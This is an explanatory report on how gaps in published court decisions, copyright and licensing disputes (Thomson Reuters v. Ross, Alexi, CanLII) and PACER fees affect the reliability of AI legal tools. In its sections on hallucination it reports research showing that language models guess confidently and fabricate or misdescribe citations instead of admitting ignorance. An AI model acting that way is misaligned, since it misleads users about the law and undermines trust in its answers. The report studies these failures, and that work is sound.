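# Uneven legal data availability and the reliability of AI legal advice

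## How legal texts reach a language model

People ask AI chatbots legal questions, and lawyers, courts and legal aid offices use related tools for research and drafting. These tools run on large language models, programs that produce text from statistical patterns in a vast body of earlier writing. A model's ability to state the law correctly depends partly on which statutes and judgments that writing contained, or on which ones the tool can look up. Access to these texts is very uneven. Some countries run public registries where anyone can download millions of court decisions, while elsewhere a judgment may exist only in a courthouse file or behind a subscription. Models also make many mistakes about law, but researchers have more often assumed than demonstrated that missing data causes them.

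### Primary law, precedent and place

Primary law consists of statutes, regulations, local ordinances and court decisions. Editorial material is what a publisher adds, such as topic indexes, notes on whether a case is still good law, and headnotes, which are short summaries of single points in a decision. In the United States, nobody owns the text of a judicial opinion, but publishers can own the editorial material. *Tasks and Roles in Legal AI* (Koenecke, Stiglitz and colleagues, 2025) traces this distinction to *Callaghan v. Myers*, an 1888 Supreme Court case. The headnotes of Westlaw, a large subscription database, have been the subject of a lawsuit over AI training.

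How much a past decision matters depends on the legal system. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) draws the usual contrast between common law courts, as in England and most of the United States, which rule on the basis of earlier decisions (precedents) as well as legislation, and civil law courts, as in France and Germany, which put the codes first and are not bound by precedent. The contrast is rough, since civil law judges also read and follow the decisions of their high courts. *LLM vs. Lawyers* (2024), a study of UK judgments, describes case law as a primary source that a court can apply just as it applies a statute. In a common law country, a gap in the available judgments can therefore leave out part of the law itself.

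Courts form a hierarchy, and a higher court's precedents bind the courts below it. The US federal system has 94 district courts, where most cases start, 13 courts of appeals above them, and the Supreme Court at the top. The rulings of a regional court of appeals bind the district courts in its region. Judges in other regions may find those rulings persuasive but are free to disagree. Each state also has its own courts and law. Lawyers call any territory or court system with its own law a jurisdiction, and a single country can contain many.

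A legal rule can be real and accurately stated and still be the wrong answer. An accurate account of California's notice period is bad advice for a tenant in Ohio. The date of a rule matters as much as its jurisdiction. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 279 Supreme Court decisions that later rulings had explicitly overruled. The text of an overruled decision does not change, so a reader has to learn that it was overruled from a later case or a publisher's notes.

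### From the judge to the model

A judge's decision in an ordinary housing dispute can influence a model's answer only if someone writes it down, which often doesn't happen. Many disputes settle, and judges decide many small matters with a spoken ruling or a one-line order, leaving no written reasoning to collect.

Courts do not always release their written judgments. In the United States, "unpublished" means that the court does not designate a decision as precedent, and many unpublished decisions are online. For England, *LLM vs. Lawyers* cites a count of 5,408 administrative court judgments from 2015 to 2020, all identified through a commercial subscription service. Only 55% appeared on BAILII, the free website for British and Irish law, and the count leaves out any judgment that the commercial service missed. *Large Language Models Meet Legal Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the field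 by Hou, Ye and colleagues (2025), reports that courts tend to withhold documents for fear of leaking legal data.

The released judgment may be a poor scan. Software that turns images into text can fail on a blurred page that a lawyer can read, and Koenecke and colleagues describe other errors specific to legal documents, such as line numbers inserted into sentences and transcripts that attribute a prosecutor's words to someone else. Clean text can also be flawed, and Hou and colleagues found that roughly 10% of the case documents they examined had errors in the stock phrases that separate facts, reasoning and outcome.

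*The Cambridge Law Corpus* (2023), a collection of UK judgments, contrasts British courts with Korean courts, which anonymise judgments as they write them and so make a large collection simpler to release. British courts leave the parties' names in, and UK law protects privacy comparatively strongly, so whoever assembles a British collection has to address the privacy of the people named.

Next, a publisher has to collect the text. Judgments are scattered across providers, and Koenecke and colleagues remark that finding out which provider has which court's decisions is a skill in itself. One example they give is PACER, the US federal courts' fee-charging records system, whose operators have little incentive to make large downloads easy. A careful publisher also records the date, the court, and any later ruling that limits or reverses the decision. A judgment without those details may be worse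 than none, because a reader cannot tell whether it still applies.

Bulk access means having permission and the technical means to download a whole collection, rather than just read its documents one at a time. *MultiLegalPile* (2023), a multilingual training collection, lists decisions of the Czech high courts under a licence that excludes commercial use. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026) takes Czech decisions from the official court databases, under open government terms. Whether a company may use a Czech Supreme Court judgment commercially can therefore depend on whose copy it downloads.

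Finally, a developer has to use the text, either for training or in a collection that the model can search. *Pile of Law* (2022), an open training collection, includes more than three million opinions from CourtListener, a free repository run by the nonprofit Free Law Project. Developers of legal models also rely mainly on case documents, according to Hou and colleagues. The companies behind the leading commercial models do not disclose their training data, so an outsider usually cannot tell whether it includes our housing judgment.

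### Why models recall rare facts badly

Training adjusts a language model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, so that the model assigns high probability to the words that tend to follow other words. The model learns facts as a by-product, and it learns some better than others. When it answers from memory, it relies on these parameters and does not look anything up.

The classic evidence that language models learn rarely mentioned facts poorly is *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), by Kandpal, Deng and colleagues. The "long tail" is the many facts that each appear rarely. They took trivia questions and counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer, such as "Dante" and "Florence" for a question about Dante's birthplace. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were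 around ten such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. People given the background text did best on the rarest questions, which suggests that those questions aren't harder in themselves. The researchers also deleted the relevant documents for a sample of questions, about 30% of the training text, and trained a smaller model from scratch. Its accuracy fell sharply on questions that had lost many documents. The counts were crude, since only about 60% of the matched documents had anything useful on the question, but the deletion experiment is good evidence that having fewer relevant documents causes lower accuracy, at least for the models of 2022.

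Newer and larger models have not escaped the pattern. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics, a task close to legal citation. For the 16 models in their main analysis they fitted the formula

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ),

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the score between 0 and 1. With α at 1.48 and β at 0.46, a tenfold larger model gained about as much as a literature more than a thousand times larger. The two variables accounted for 60% of the variation. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best performer, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with 32 works. These are correlations, and S only stands in for training text that the researchers could not see.

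The likely reason that language models miss obscure facts has changed from not storing them to failing to recall them. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested storage by giving each model the passage leading up to a fact on Wikipedia and checking whether the model could complete it. It tested recall by asking for the same fact without the passage. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts. But among stored facts, Gemini 3 Pro recalled 84.6% of those from the most visited pages and only 63.3% of those from the least visited. Letting the model work through intermediate steps before answering recovered many of the facts it had otherwise failed to recall.

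It is uncertain how far this applies to law, because Wikipedia is more likely than almost any other text to be in a training set. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a research review by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), places local statutes, the procedural rules of lower courts and seldom-cited cases in the long tail. A model may have stored some of that material but have trouble recalling it. If a court never released a judgment, the model has not stored it, and extra computation will not retrieve it.

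### Why the answer still comes with a citation

Gaps in a model's knowledge would do less harm if its answers flagged them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why they often don't. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern from which a model could work them out. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect a freshly trained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The volume and page numbers of law reports are similarly hard to infer. But the form of a citation is very regular and occurs millions of times, so a model can reproduce the form perfectly while filling in the wrong numbers. Smith and colleagues saw a crude version of this in a small model, Qwen3 8B, which supplied an author named Smith for all 24 topics.

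Later training teaches models to admit ignorance to some extent. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward guessing instead, because they give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know".

Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, used American case law to test whether models guess when none of the listed answers is right. Each question showed a passage that cites a case and asked which of several holdings (the rules that courts laid down) the case stood for. In 1,670 of 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case and offered "none of these" as an option. Six general-purpose models picked a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of those questions. The strongest models could name the right holding from the citation alone about three times in four, so they had absorbed much of this case law, and scarce data is a poor explanation for their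 wrong guesses.

### Three kinds of legal error

Researchers use the term "legal hallucination" for any statement by a model that does not match the law. The term covers errors that differ greatly in their causes and in how they can be detected.

A model may invent a source, and courts have penalized lawyers for citations fabricated this way. Parts of a fabricated citation may be real. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives the example of "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". The volume and page exist, but the case printed there is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* A reader with a good index of cases can find this mistake in seconds.

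A model may also misdescribe a real source by giving the wrong page, altering a quotation or reporting a holding that the court never reached. An index won't reveal these errors, so someone has to read the opinion.

The classification that Liu and colleagues drew up from court filings does not include jurisdiction confusion, where a model applies the law of one place to a question governed by the law of another. The omission is understandable because such a citation can pass every check on their list, with a real case and the correct name, page, quotation and holding. A reader can notice the error only by knowing where the user is and which courts' decisions are binding there.

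These errors can have different causes. We would expect a model to invent law where it learned little about the subject in training, but it can misdescribe a text even when given the whole of it. Confusion between jurisdictions may result from abundant data as much as from scarce data, if the law of a large, well-documented place crowds out that of a small one. Dahl and colleagues raised this concern when they warned that models could give users a "falsely homogeneous" picture of the law. Scarce data also makes errors about poorly published courts harder to catch, whatever their cause. Liu and colleagues found that limited access to legal databases held back even the best automated citation checkers.

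### Retrieval

Retrieval, or retrieval-augmented generation, reduces how much a model has to recall from training. Software searches a collection for passages that match the question and adds the best ones to the prompt, which the model then uses to write its answer. Kandpal and colleagues tested an ideal case by giving models the paragraph that contained the answer. Accuracy rose dramatically, most of all for rare facts. Keyword search over Wikipedia also helped, though the search itself did slightly worse on rare facts. *NanoKnow* (2026), a study of a small model with public training data, found that even with supporting text, accuracy tended to be higher for answers that had appeared often in training.

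Retrieval can find a decision only if the collection holds it, so the obstacles that keep decisions from reaching a publisher also limit retrieval. The search must also account for which court issued a decision and when. Koenecke and colleagues point out that a later decision may have overruled the case whose wording best fits a question. The best match may also come from the wrong state.

### Scarce data or something else

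*Place Matters* (2025), a comparison of three English-speaking cities, suggests that models err less about larger jurisdictions because the web contains more text about their laws. The paper calls this explanation plausible but notes that the training data could not be inspected. Other differences between places may also affect measured accuracy. The law on a given problem may be settled in one city and contested in another, which makes the question harder for anybody. Users often do not say where they live, and a model may then assume a country. Languages differ, and so does the quality of the reference answers that graders use. Models presumably tend to guess everywhere, but guessing does the most damage where they have the least information. The resulting errors can therefore look like an effect of scarce data, even though part of the remedy would be a model that declines to answer.

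Kandpal and colleagues could separate such explanations because they had the training text, counted the documents, removed some and trained again. For law, only the developers of the commercial models could repeat this. Everyone else has to test indirectly, by checking whether errors within a single country rise as cases become more obscure, and whether they fall when the model is given the right text or when the user merely names the place.

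## Three disputes over who may use court decisions: Ross, Alexi and CanLII

American judicial opinions are free of copyright, but a developer building a legal AI tool may still need a publisher's permission. The publisher may hold copyright in its editorial material, supply opinions under a contract that limits their use, or post them on a website whose terms forbid bulk downloading. Each of these barriers has led to a lawsuit against an AI company. The copyright case, *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, has gone furthest.

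### Why Ross wanted headnotes

Ross Intelligence grew out of three University of Toronto students' entry in an IBM competition. They wanted to build a search engine that would take a legal question in ordinary English and return relevant passages from judicial opinions, without writing answers of its own. About ten million uncopyrighted opinions were available to Ross, according to the appeals court's opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026).

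To train its search engine, Ross needed examples of legal questions, each paired with passages that answered it and passages that did not, but the opinions did not come with such questions. Westlaw's headnotes came close to providing these examples because each one links to the passage it summarises. If someone rewrites a headnote as a question, the linked passage is probably a good answer.

Ross asked Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, for a licence to train on its content. Thomson Reuters refused, according to *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025), the law firm Skadden's account of the trial court's ruling. Ross then hired LegalEase Solutions, which produced about 25,000 training memos with the help of a subcontractor.

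Each memo paired a legal question with four to six passages from judicial opinions. The writers graded every passage "great", "good", "topical" or "irrelevant", and each memo had to include at least one of each. They based their questions on thousands of Westlaw headnotes, which made the questions easy to frame. The "great" passage was most often the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote.

Suppose a headnote reads, "A landlord who accepts late rent does not waive the right to evict for later defaults." A memo writer could turn this into the question "Does a landlord who accepts late rent waive the right to evict for later defaults?" and grade the passage linked to the headnote "great". A passage about late rent in general might be graded "topical", and one about parking "irrelevant". With four to six passages per memo, the full set had 100,000 to 150,000 graded examples. The software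 learned from them which features of a passage showed that it answered a question.

Thomson Reuters had also trained an AI search function of its own, WestSearch Plus, on the headnotes.

Ross therefore had plenty of primary law but too few expert judgments about which questions that law answered. The courts did not have to decide how much the headnotes improved Ross's results, so the case is not evidence that a tool trained without them would be less accurate.

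### How 21,787 headnotes became 2,243

Thomson Reuters sued Ross in 2020. Ross closed its platform the next year, citing the cost of the lawsuit, but the case continued. Thomson Reuters claimed that Ross had infringed its copyright in 21,787 headnotes, according to the ABA Journal. In February 2025 the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, ruled that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 of them and left the rest for trial.

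It was difficult to prove where the memo writers had found their words. Westlaw's editors generally follow the court's language, so a question that resembled a headnote could have come from the opinion instead. Ross's own expert identified 2,830 headnotes where the memo question closely resembled the headnote but differed significantly from the opinion. Bibas compared the three texts for each headnote and concluded that for 2,243 of them, about 79%, no reasonable juror could doubt the copying.

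This method selected the headnotes whose wording differed most clearly from the judge's. A publisher can most easily show creativity in those headnotes, so the result is limited evidence about the other 19,544.

Ross's appeal concerned whether the headnotes were original enough for copyright, and whether Ross had made fair use of them. Ross did not dispute that LegalEase and its subcontractor had copied headnotes, or that Ross was responsible for what they did. On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware, ruled for Thomson Reuters on both questions. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) reported that this was the first ruling by a US appeals court on copyright and AI training.

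### Can anyone own a summary of the law?

American copyright protects a text only if its author contributed at least a little creativity. In 2023 Bibas thought a headnote's protection depended on how much it overlapped with the opinion. By 2025 he had changed his mind and concluded that an editor could add creativity by "distilling, synthesizing or explaining part of an opinion", and he compared the editor's judgment to a sculptor's.

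The Third Circuit agreed that the headnotes were original. The editors had to choose which legal issue each headnote would address and which facts and reasoning to include, and they had to make it clear to someone who had not read the opinion. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) quotes the court's conclusion that these decisions showed "the requisite minimal 'creative spark'". *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), a technology commentator's analysis, notes that the court did not decide whether a headnote that repeats a judge's words verbatim would be original, since none of the 2,243 headnotes did so.

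The main objection rests on a rule called merger. When an idea can be expressed in only a few ways, copyright does not protect the expression, because owning the words would amount to owning the idea. Mondaq's *Copying Westlaw headnotes to train AI legal search competitor* reports that Bibas rejected the argument briefly, because "there are many ways to express points of law". Several legal research companies supporting Ross made it again on appeal in the *Brief of Amici Curiae Next-Generation Legal Research and Technology Platforms* (2025).

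After the appeals court ruled, Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticised the court for getting the merger doctrine wrong. On this view, a headnote may be nearly the only way to state a holding, because a small change in wording can change the law it describes. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, defended the ruling in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* and treated the court's reasoning as a warning to companies that train chatbots.

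The merger argument is persuasive for some headnotes. For example, there are few accurate ways to write that the time to appeal starts when the clerk enters judgment. The argument is less persuasive for a headnote that condenses three paragraphs of facts and reasoning, because two competent editors would probably word it differently.

Bibas chose 2,243 headnotes that differed substantially from the text of the opinions, which also counts against the argument. Each point had at least two wordings, the judge's and the editor's. A critic could reply that the judge's version was long and that there may still be only a few ways to state the point in one short sentence. Settling this would require having several editors summarise the same passages independently and comparing the results.

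### Why training did not count as fair use

Fair use allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, the amount taken and the effect on the market.

Ross's best argument was that it used the headnotes for a different purpose. Westlaw shows them to lawyers, whereas Ross used them only to train software and showed its customers only passages from public opinions. The Third Circuit accepted that this intermediate step arguably made a slight difference. But both companies used the headnotes to help people find relevant law, so the court called Ross's use "minimally transformative, at best".

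Earlier cases had allowed companies to copy whole works for a technical purpose. Google scanned entire books to build a search tool, and software makers copied rivals' programs to reach functional elements that copyright did not protect. Brinsa explains why the court treated Ross differently. Google's search tool served a different purpose from the books and could lead readers to buy them, whereas Ross wanted to replace Westlaw. The software makers had needed to copy, but Ross could have written its questions from the ten million opinions, and the court wrote that ease, unlike necessity, does not justify copying.

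The nature of the work slightly favoured Ross, because the headnotes were published and largely factual. The two courts disagreed about the amount taken. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* notes that Bibas had decided this factor for Ross. On appeal, Ross pointed out that it had taken only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, which matches the 21,787 in the original claim. The Third Circuit answered that each headnote was a complete work, and that Ross had no need to take any when the opinions were freely available.

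Both courts found that market harm favoured Thomson Reuters. Ross had advertised itself as an alternative to Westlaw, and some law firms had switched. Bibas had also found that Ross harmed a possible market for licensing headnotes as AI training data. He put the burden on Ross to show that no such market existed. If other courts follow him, a publisher could cite lost licence fees as harm even where the AI product does not compete with its own.

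Ross argued that a ruling against it would hold back legal technology and reduce public access to the law. Thomson Reuters replied that the case was not about who owns the law. Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted* reports the publisher's argument that Ross could have built its product from the opinions it already had. The reply is strong as far as the opinions go, but it leaves out the cost of reproducing the editorial system that Westlaw built over many decades, which a start-up may be unable to afford even with free access to every opinion.

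At the June hearing, Ross's lawyer argued that another Third Circuit decision, *ASTM v. UpCodes* from April 2026, required the judges to reverse Bibas, according to the court's transcript (Third Circuit, 2026). UpCodes publishes building codes online, including technical standards that private organisations wrote and governments adopted. The comparison has an obvious weakness, since people must obey a standard that a government has adopted but not a Westlaw headnote.

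The ruling does not decide whether companies may train chatbots on copyrighted text. The court stressed that Ross's system was not generative, but copyright lawyers expect others to test the court's reasoning almost immediately in the pending chatbot cases, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. A chatbot company could argue that its product serves a different purpose from the works it was trained on. That argument would be harder to make for a company whose chatbot answers legal research questions.

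The panel's decision may not be final. Ross asked for more time to seek a rehearing, and Thomson Reuters did not object, according to PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence tells the Third Circuit it will petition for rehearing* (2026). Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told* reports that Ross then urged the full Third Circuit to take up the case, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question".

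### Alexi and the limits of a licence

A company that avoids headnotes and pays for a collection of opinions can still be sued. In 2021 Fastcase, an American legal research company, licensed case law data to Alexi, a Toronto company that sells AI research tools. Fastcase later merged with vLex, another research company. Clio, which makes software for running law firms, bought vLex in 2025. Fastcase sued Alexi that November, alleging that the licence covered only internal research and that Alexi had used the data to build a competing product. Alexi denied breaking the agreement and brought an antitrust counterclaim.

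Fastcase's contract claim does not depend on the copyright questions that decided the Ross case. Fastcase has to show what Alexi agreed to and that Alexi broke the agreement, but not that an opinion or a summary is creative. American courts have enforced such agreements even for material that copyright does not protect. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court upheld a licence that restricted commercial use of a telephone directory on CD-ROM, although it assumed that copyright did not protect the listings.

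A phrase such as "internal research" is hard to apply to AI. A company trains its model internally, and its staff may be the only people who open the source files. But customers receive answers that depend on those files, and a research tool may also show them the opinions themselves. People drafting a data licence in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared, had less reason to separate these uses. A court can look at the wording, the price and how the parties behaved, but the result will depend heavily on that one agreement and would not tell another developer what a differently worded licence permits.

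The counterclaim raises a problem that a better-drafted licence may not solve. A developer can license data from a company with no competing AI product, and a competitor can then buy that company. The new owner has a reason to read the licence narrowly or let it expire. American antitrust law rarely requires a business to supply its competitors. The Supreme Court upheld liability in *Aspen Skiing* (1985), where a ski company ended a long-standing and profitable arrangement with a smaller rival, but later decisions have treated that case as near the outer limit of antitrust liability. A developer who loses access to data because of an acquisition therefore cannot count on a court to restore it.

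### CanLII and the difference between reading and downloading

Anyone can read Canadian court decisions for free on the website of the Canadian Legal Information Institute (CanLII), a nonprofit founded and funded by the law societies that regulate Canada's lawyers. CanLII's terms of use prohibit bulk downloading.

In November 2024 CanLII sued Caseway, a legal AI company, in British Columbia. It alleged that Caseway had infringed copyright and breached CanLII's terms of use by copying about 3.5 million records. No court tested that number. The parties settled confidentially in 2026, so the public does not know whether Caseway paid anything, deleted any records or received permission to use them.

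The settlement also left two legal questions unanswered. One is whether CanLII holds copyright in anything a developer would want. The Supreme Court of Canada held in *CCH Canadian v. Law Society of Upper Canada* (2004) that publishers could hold copyright in headnotes and edited compilations of cases, but not in the judges' reasons by themselves. CanLII's claim would therefore have depended largely on its own selection and editing.

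The other question is whether a website's terms bind someone who never signed them. In *Century 21 Canada v. Rogers Communications* (2011), the Supreme Court of British Columbia enforced such terms against a company that kept copying property listings automatically after learning of the terms. But the listings were a business's own material, and a judge might take a different view of public judgments for which CanLII is the main free source.

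CanLII's reasons for restricting access include privacy and funding. Judgments may describe a person's divorce, illness or criminal record, and they become more intrusive when anyone can find them by searching for a name. Globe24h, a website run from Romania, republished Canadian decisions so that search engines could find them, then charged people to have their details removed. Canada's Federal Court ruled in 2017 that this broke Canadian privacy law. Bulk copies also make corrections harder. If a court orders a name removed after publication, CanLII can change its own page but not the copies others have downloaded, and a developer cannot easily remove the name from a model that has already learned it.

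Lawyers fund CanLII through their law societies, but a company that copied the collection could sell a product based on it without contributing. If such products drew users away, the law societies might become less willing to pay.

Access to Algorithmic Justice (A2AJ), a Canadian research project, argues that CanLII's restrictions impede access to the law. It has assembled an open, downloadable dataset of Canadian decisions. Coverage starts in a different year for each court, and some courts are missing. A developer who relies on the dataset needs to check whether it includes the court that would hear a user's case and how far back that court's decisions go. A tool can have many federal decisions but few from the provincial courts and tribunals that handle most everyday disputes.

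Privacy is a good reason to control what people do with judgments, but a weaker one for refusing all bulk access. CanLII could require developers to apply corrections, keep names out of search engines and delete decisions on request. It could also charge commercial users to help fund itself. These conditions would take staff time to enforce and would not stop someone determined to break them. A2AJ's criticism is strongest where a court gives its decisions to CanLII and offers no bulk copy of its own, because CanLII then controls, through its terms, who can build anything from those decisions.

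### What a new developer can still use

After Ross, an American developer can train on judicial opinions without infringing Westlaw's copyright if the copies leave out its headnotes. The developer can also write training questions from the opinions. This was slow and expensive when Ross commissioned its memos, but a current language model can draft thousands of questions cheaply, and lawyers can check a sample. Notes on whether a case is still good law are harder to replace, because producing them means reading later decisions and judging their effect on earlier ones. The Third Circuit did not rule on Westlaw's system for classifying cases by topic, because Ross's briefs did not challenge the system's originality.

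A developer who licenses court opinions should settle in writing whether the licence covers training, search and showing the text to customers, and what happens if a competitor buys the supplier. CourtListener, the free American repository, can reduce dependence on suppliers, but only for the decisions it holds.

In Canada, a developer can seek CanLII's permission, collect decisions from courts that allow it, or start with A2AJ's dataset. The Caseway settlement leaves unclear what would happen to a developer who copied CanLII's collection without permission. A cautious company will probably leave out courts whose decisions it cannot obtain lawfully, and users may not be able to tell from its tool's answers which courts are missing.

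## American decisions and local laws missing from databases

*Missing Decisions* (McAlister, 2021) found that a 2017 decision of a US federal appeals court was missing from Westlaw, its main rival Lexis and their competitor Bloomberg Law, although a lawyer who subscribes to Westlaw and Lexis might expect to find every recent decision of those courts there. The case, *Jones v. Gelb*, was brought by Antonio Jones, a prisoner without a lawyer, who said that a guard had pepper-sprayed him several times while he sat on the ground in arm and leg restraints. The trial court ruled for the guard without a trial. In March 2017 the First Circuit in Boston revived the claim in a decision of more than 1,000 words, citing rulings from other regions in support.

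### Counting the missing appeals

Twelve of the thirteen federal appeals courts each cover a region, called a circuit. They report to a central office how many appeals they decide on the merits, meaning on the substance of the case rather than on something like a missed deadline. McAlister took each regional court's count for a twelve-month period and searched the databases for everything from that court dated in that period.

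For the year ending in September 2017, the courts reported 34,045 merits decisions. Westlaw returned 24,446 documents and Lexis 24,826, each more than a quarter below the courts' count. The shortfall was at least 25% in most circuits, but a few circuits had almost none.

| Court | Merits decisions reported | Documents on Westlaw | Documents on Lexis |
|---|---|---|---|
| D.C. Circuit | 481 | 526 | 917 |
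| First Circuit | 904 | 507 | 493 |
| Fourth Circuit | 3,397 | 3,303 | 3,260 |
| Sixth Circuit | 3,616 | 1,853 | 1,957 |
| Ninth Circuit | 7,456 | 5,219 | 5,093 |
| All twelve | 34,045 | 24,446 | 24,826 |

The real gap was probably larger, because the search results included duplicates and procedural orders that the courts' counts left out. That is how Lexis could have 917 documents for the D.C. Circuit's 481 decisions. The totals for the next year, 2018, overstate coverage for the same reason. Lexis returned 33,528 documents for 31,408 decisions, but 11,546 of those documents came from the Ninth Circuit, which had reported only 7,386 decisions. For the First Circuit, Lexis had 334 documents for 760 decisions.

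McAlister traced the gap to how courts label their work. A 2002 federal law requires courts to post their "written opinions" online for free. The First Circuit posts the decisions it calls opinions, but it leaves many of its "judgments" in the fee-charging PACER system, even when they contain several pages of reasoning. The commercial databases mostly collect from the free websites and don't usually pay for the rest unless a customer asks. Representatives of both Westlaw and Lexis indicated to McAlister that their coverage was complete, so the companies' staff seem not to have known about the gap. An AI developer who collects decisions from the same free websites would presumably miss the same cases.

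### Whose appeals go missing

McAlister listed a year of First Circuit judgments from PACER and looked for each one in the three databases. Of 625 ordinary appeals decided on the merits, 253 were missing from all three. People without lawyers had brought 49% of the missing appeals but only 32% of all cases the court closed that year. Criminal appeals made up 67% of the missing decisions but 32% of the court's merits decisions.

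Half of these decisions had 140 words or fewer, and about a fifth cited no case. The decisions were also unpublished, so later courts need not follow them, although lawyers may cite them. A model trained without them therefore misses fewer legal rules than one might expect from the number of missing decisions.

McAlister argues that at least 70% of the missing decisions have some value because they explain how the law applies to particular facts. These explanations matter most where the law develops through examples, such as the law on how much force a guard may use. Someone who sues an official for damages often has to show that earlier cases had made the official's duty clear. The government's lawyers may remember a missing decision because they argued the case, but a prisoner has almost no way to learn that it exists.

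The First Circuit is a small court, and McAlister warns against assuming that the others are like it. The national totals have weaknesses too. Rantanen (2022), in *Missing Decisions and the United States Court of Appeals*, pointed out that they came from summary tables instead of individual case records and left out the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals among others. He checked that court case by case and found that 497 of the 1,636 appeals filed there in 2015, or 30%, had no final document on the court's website. But in most of those, the appellant had withdrawn or failed to pursue the appeal. After he excluded these and similar cases, 102 appeals remained, or 6% of the total, and only 16 of them had ended in a decision on the merits.

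The Federal Circuit's small gap shows that a court can post nearly all its merits decisions. Rantanen's figures also show how misleading a raw count can be, although McAlister had already excluded procedural dismissals from hers. But Rantanen found that the court had posted decisions for only two of 45 special petitions, such as requests to overrule a trial judge before a case ends.

McAlister then did her own case-by-case study, *Bottom-Rung Appeals* (2023). She and her assistants checked the regional courts' merits decisions from January to June 2017 against Bloomberg Law. They found 11,065 of the 18,182 decisions, so 39% were apparently missing.

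Part of that gap came from a reporting error. The Third Circuit decided at least 510 appeals over Fosamax, an osteoporosis drug, in one opinion but reported them as separate cases, which accounts for more than half of its apparent gap. Without the Fosamax appeals and others that probably had the same problem, 6,370 decisions were still missing, or about 36%. That is more than McAlister's first study estimated for Bloomberg Law.

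The national pattern resembled the First Circuit's. Appellants without lawyers brought 72% of the missing cases, compared with about 49% of appeals overall. Prisoners, criminal defendants and immigrants accounted for 85% of the missing cases. Many of these cases were routine. About two-fifths did not begin as appeals from a lower court, and most of those were prisoners' requests for permission to challenge a conviction or sentence again. But in nearly 7% of the missing ordinary appeals, the appellant won at least in part or the case was sent back for reconsideration.

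Even the decisions that do reach the databases contain less reasoning when they concern people without lawyers. McAlister found that in comparable appeals, these decisions were on average about half as long as those for people with lawyers. A developer who collected every available decision would therefore still have less reasoning to train on in the areas of law where people most often represent themselves.

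### Federal trial courts and PACER

Coverage of the federal trial courts is also patchy. McAlister describes earlier research by Elizabeth McCuskey, who found reasoned trial court opinions that were available only in the case files, not on Westlaw or Lexis. McCuskey called them "submerged precedent". Christina Boyd, Pauline Kim and Margo Schlanger found that the trial courts' work looks very different depending on which source a researcher uses.

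Nearly all of these documents are on PACER, but they are hard to find there. A user can look up a case by name or number but cannot search the text for a phrase such as "pepper spray". PACER charges ten cents a page, including for search results, although documents that courts label as opinions are free. McAlister spent more than $80 to track down about 250 missing decisions. The price will rise to twelve cents on January 1, 2027, according to *FLP Insider* (2026), a newsletter from Free Law Project, the nonprofit that runs CourtListener.

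These fees are minor for someone who wants one document, and PACER waives small quarterly bills. But at twelve cents a page, a collection of a million ten-page documents would cost $1.2 million.

The Free Law Project avoids part of this cost with RECAP, a browser extension that copies documents into a free archive as its users buy them from PACER. More than 30,000 people have installed it, according to Free Law Project's *Legal Data Resources*. The archive lists nearly every federal case and has hundreds of millions of docket entries, one-line records of each filing or order. But it has only tens of millions of the documents, according to Free Law Project's *CourtListener Research and Awareness Website*. Many of those are there only because somebody paid for them, so the archive presumably covers a famous antitrust case far better than a prisoner's handwritten complaint.

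Congress has tried to abolish the fees before. The House of Representatives passed an Open Courts Act in December 2020 that would have replaced PACER with a free, searchable system, but the Senate never voted on it. A Senate committee approved a 2021 version, but it went no further. The latest attempt, the Open Courts Act of 2026, had not stopped the fee increase by late October, when the Free Law Project was still telling its supporters to expect the increase.

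McAlister proposes that courts post every final decision by a judge on a free website, a smaller change that they could make themselves. Rantanen supports the idea and notes that the Federal Circuit already records when each appeal ends. Posting these decisions would fill most of the gap that McAlister measured, at least for new cases. It would do less for the trial courts, where many of the important rulings come before the final one.

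### Scanning the law books

Older decisions are much better covered, because courts and publishers printed them in books and libraries kept the books. Harvard's law library scanned its collection for the Caselaw Access Project. According to Lissner's *All the Case Law* (2024), the library released all of it to the public in 2024, more than forty million pages from forty thousand books. The release included nearly seven million cases, according to infoDOCKET's *Harvard Law School Digitization Project Publishes Nearly 7 Million Court Cases Online* (2024).

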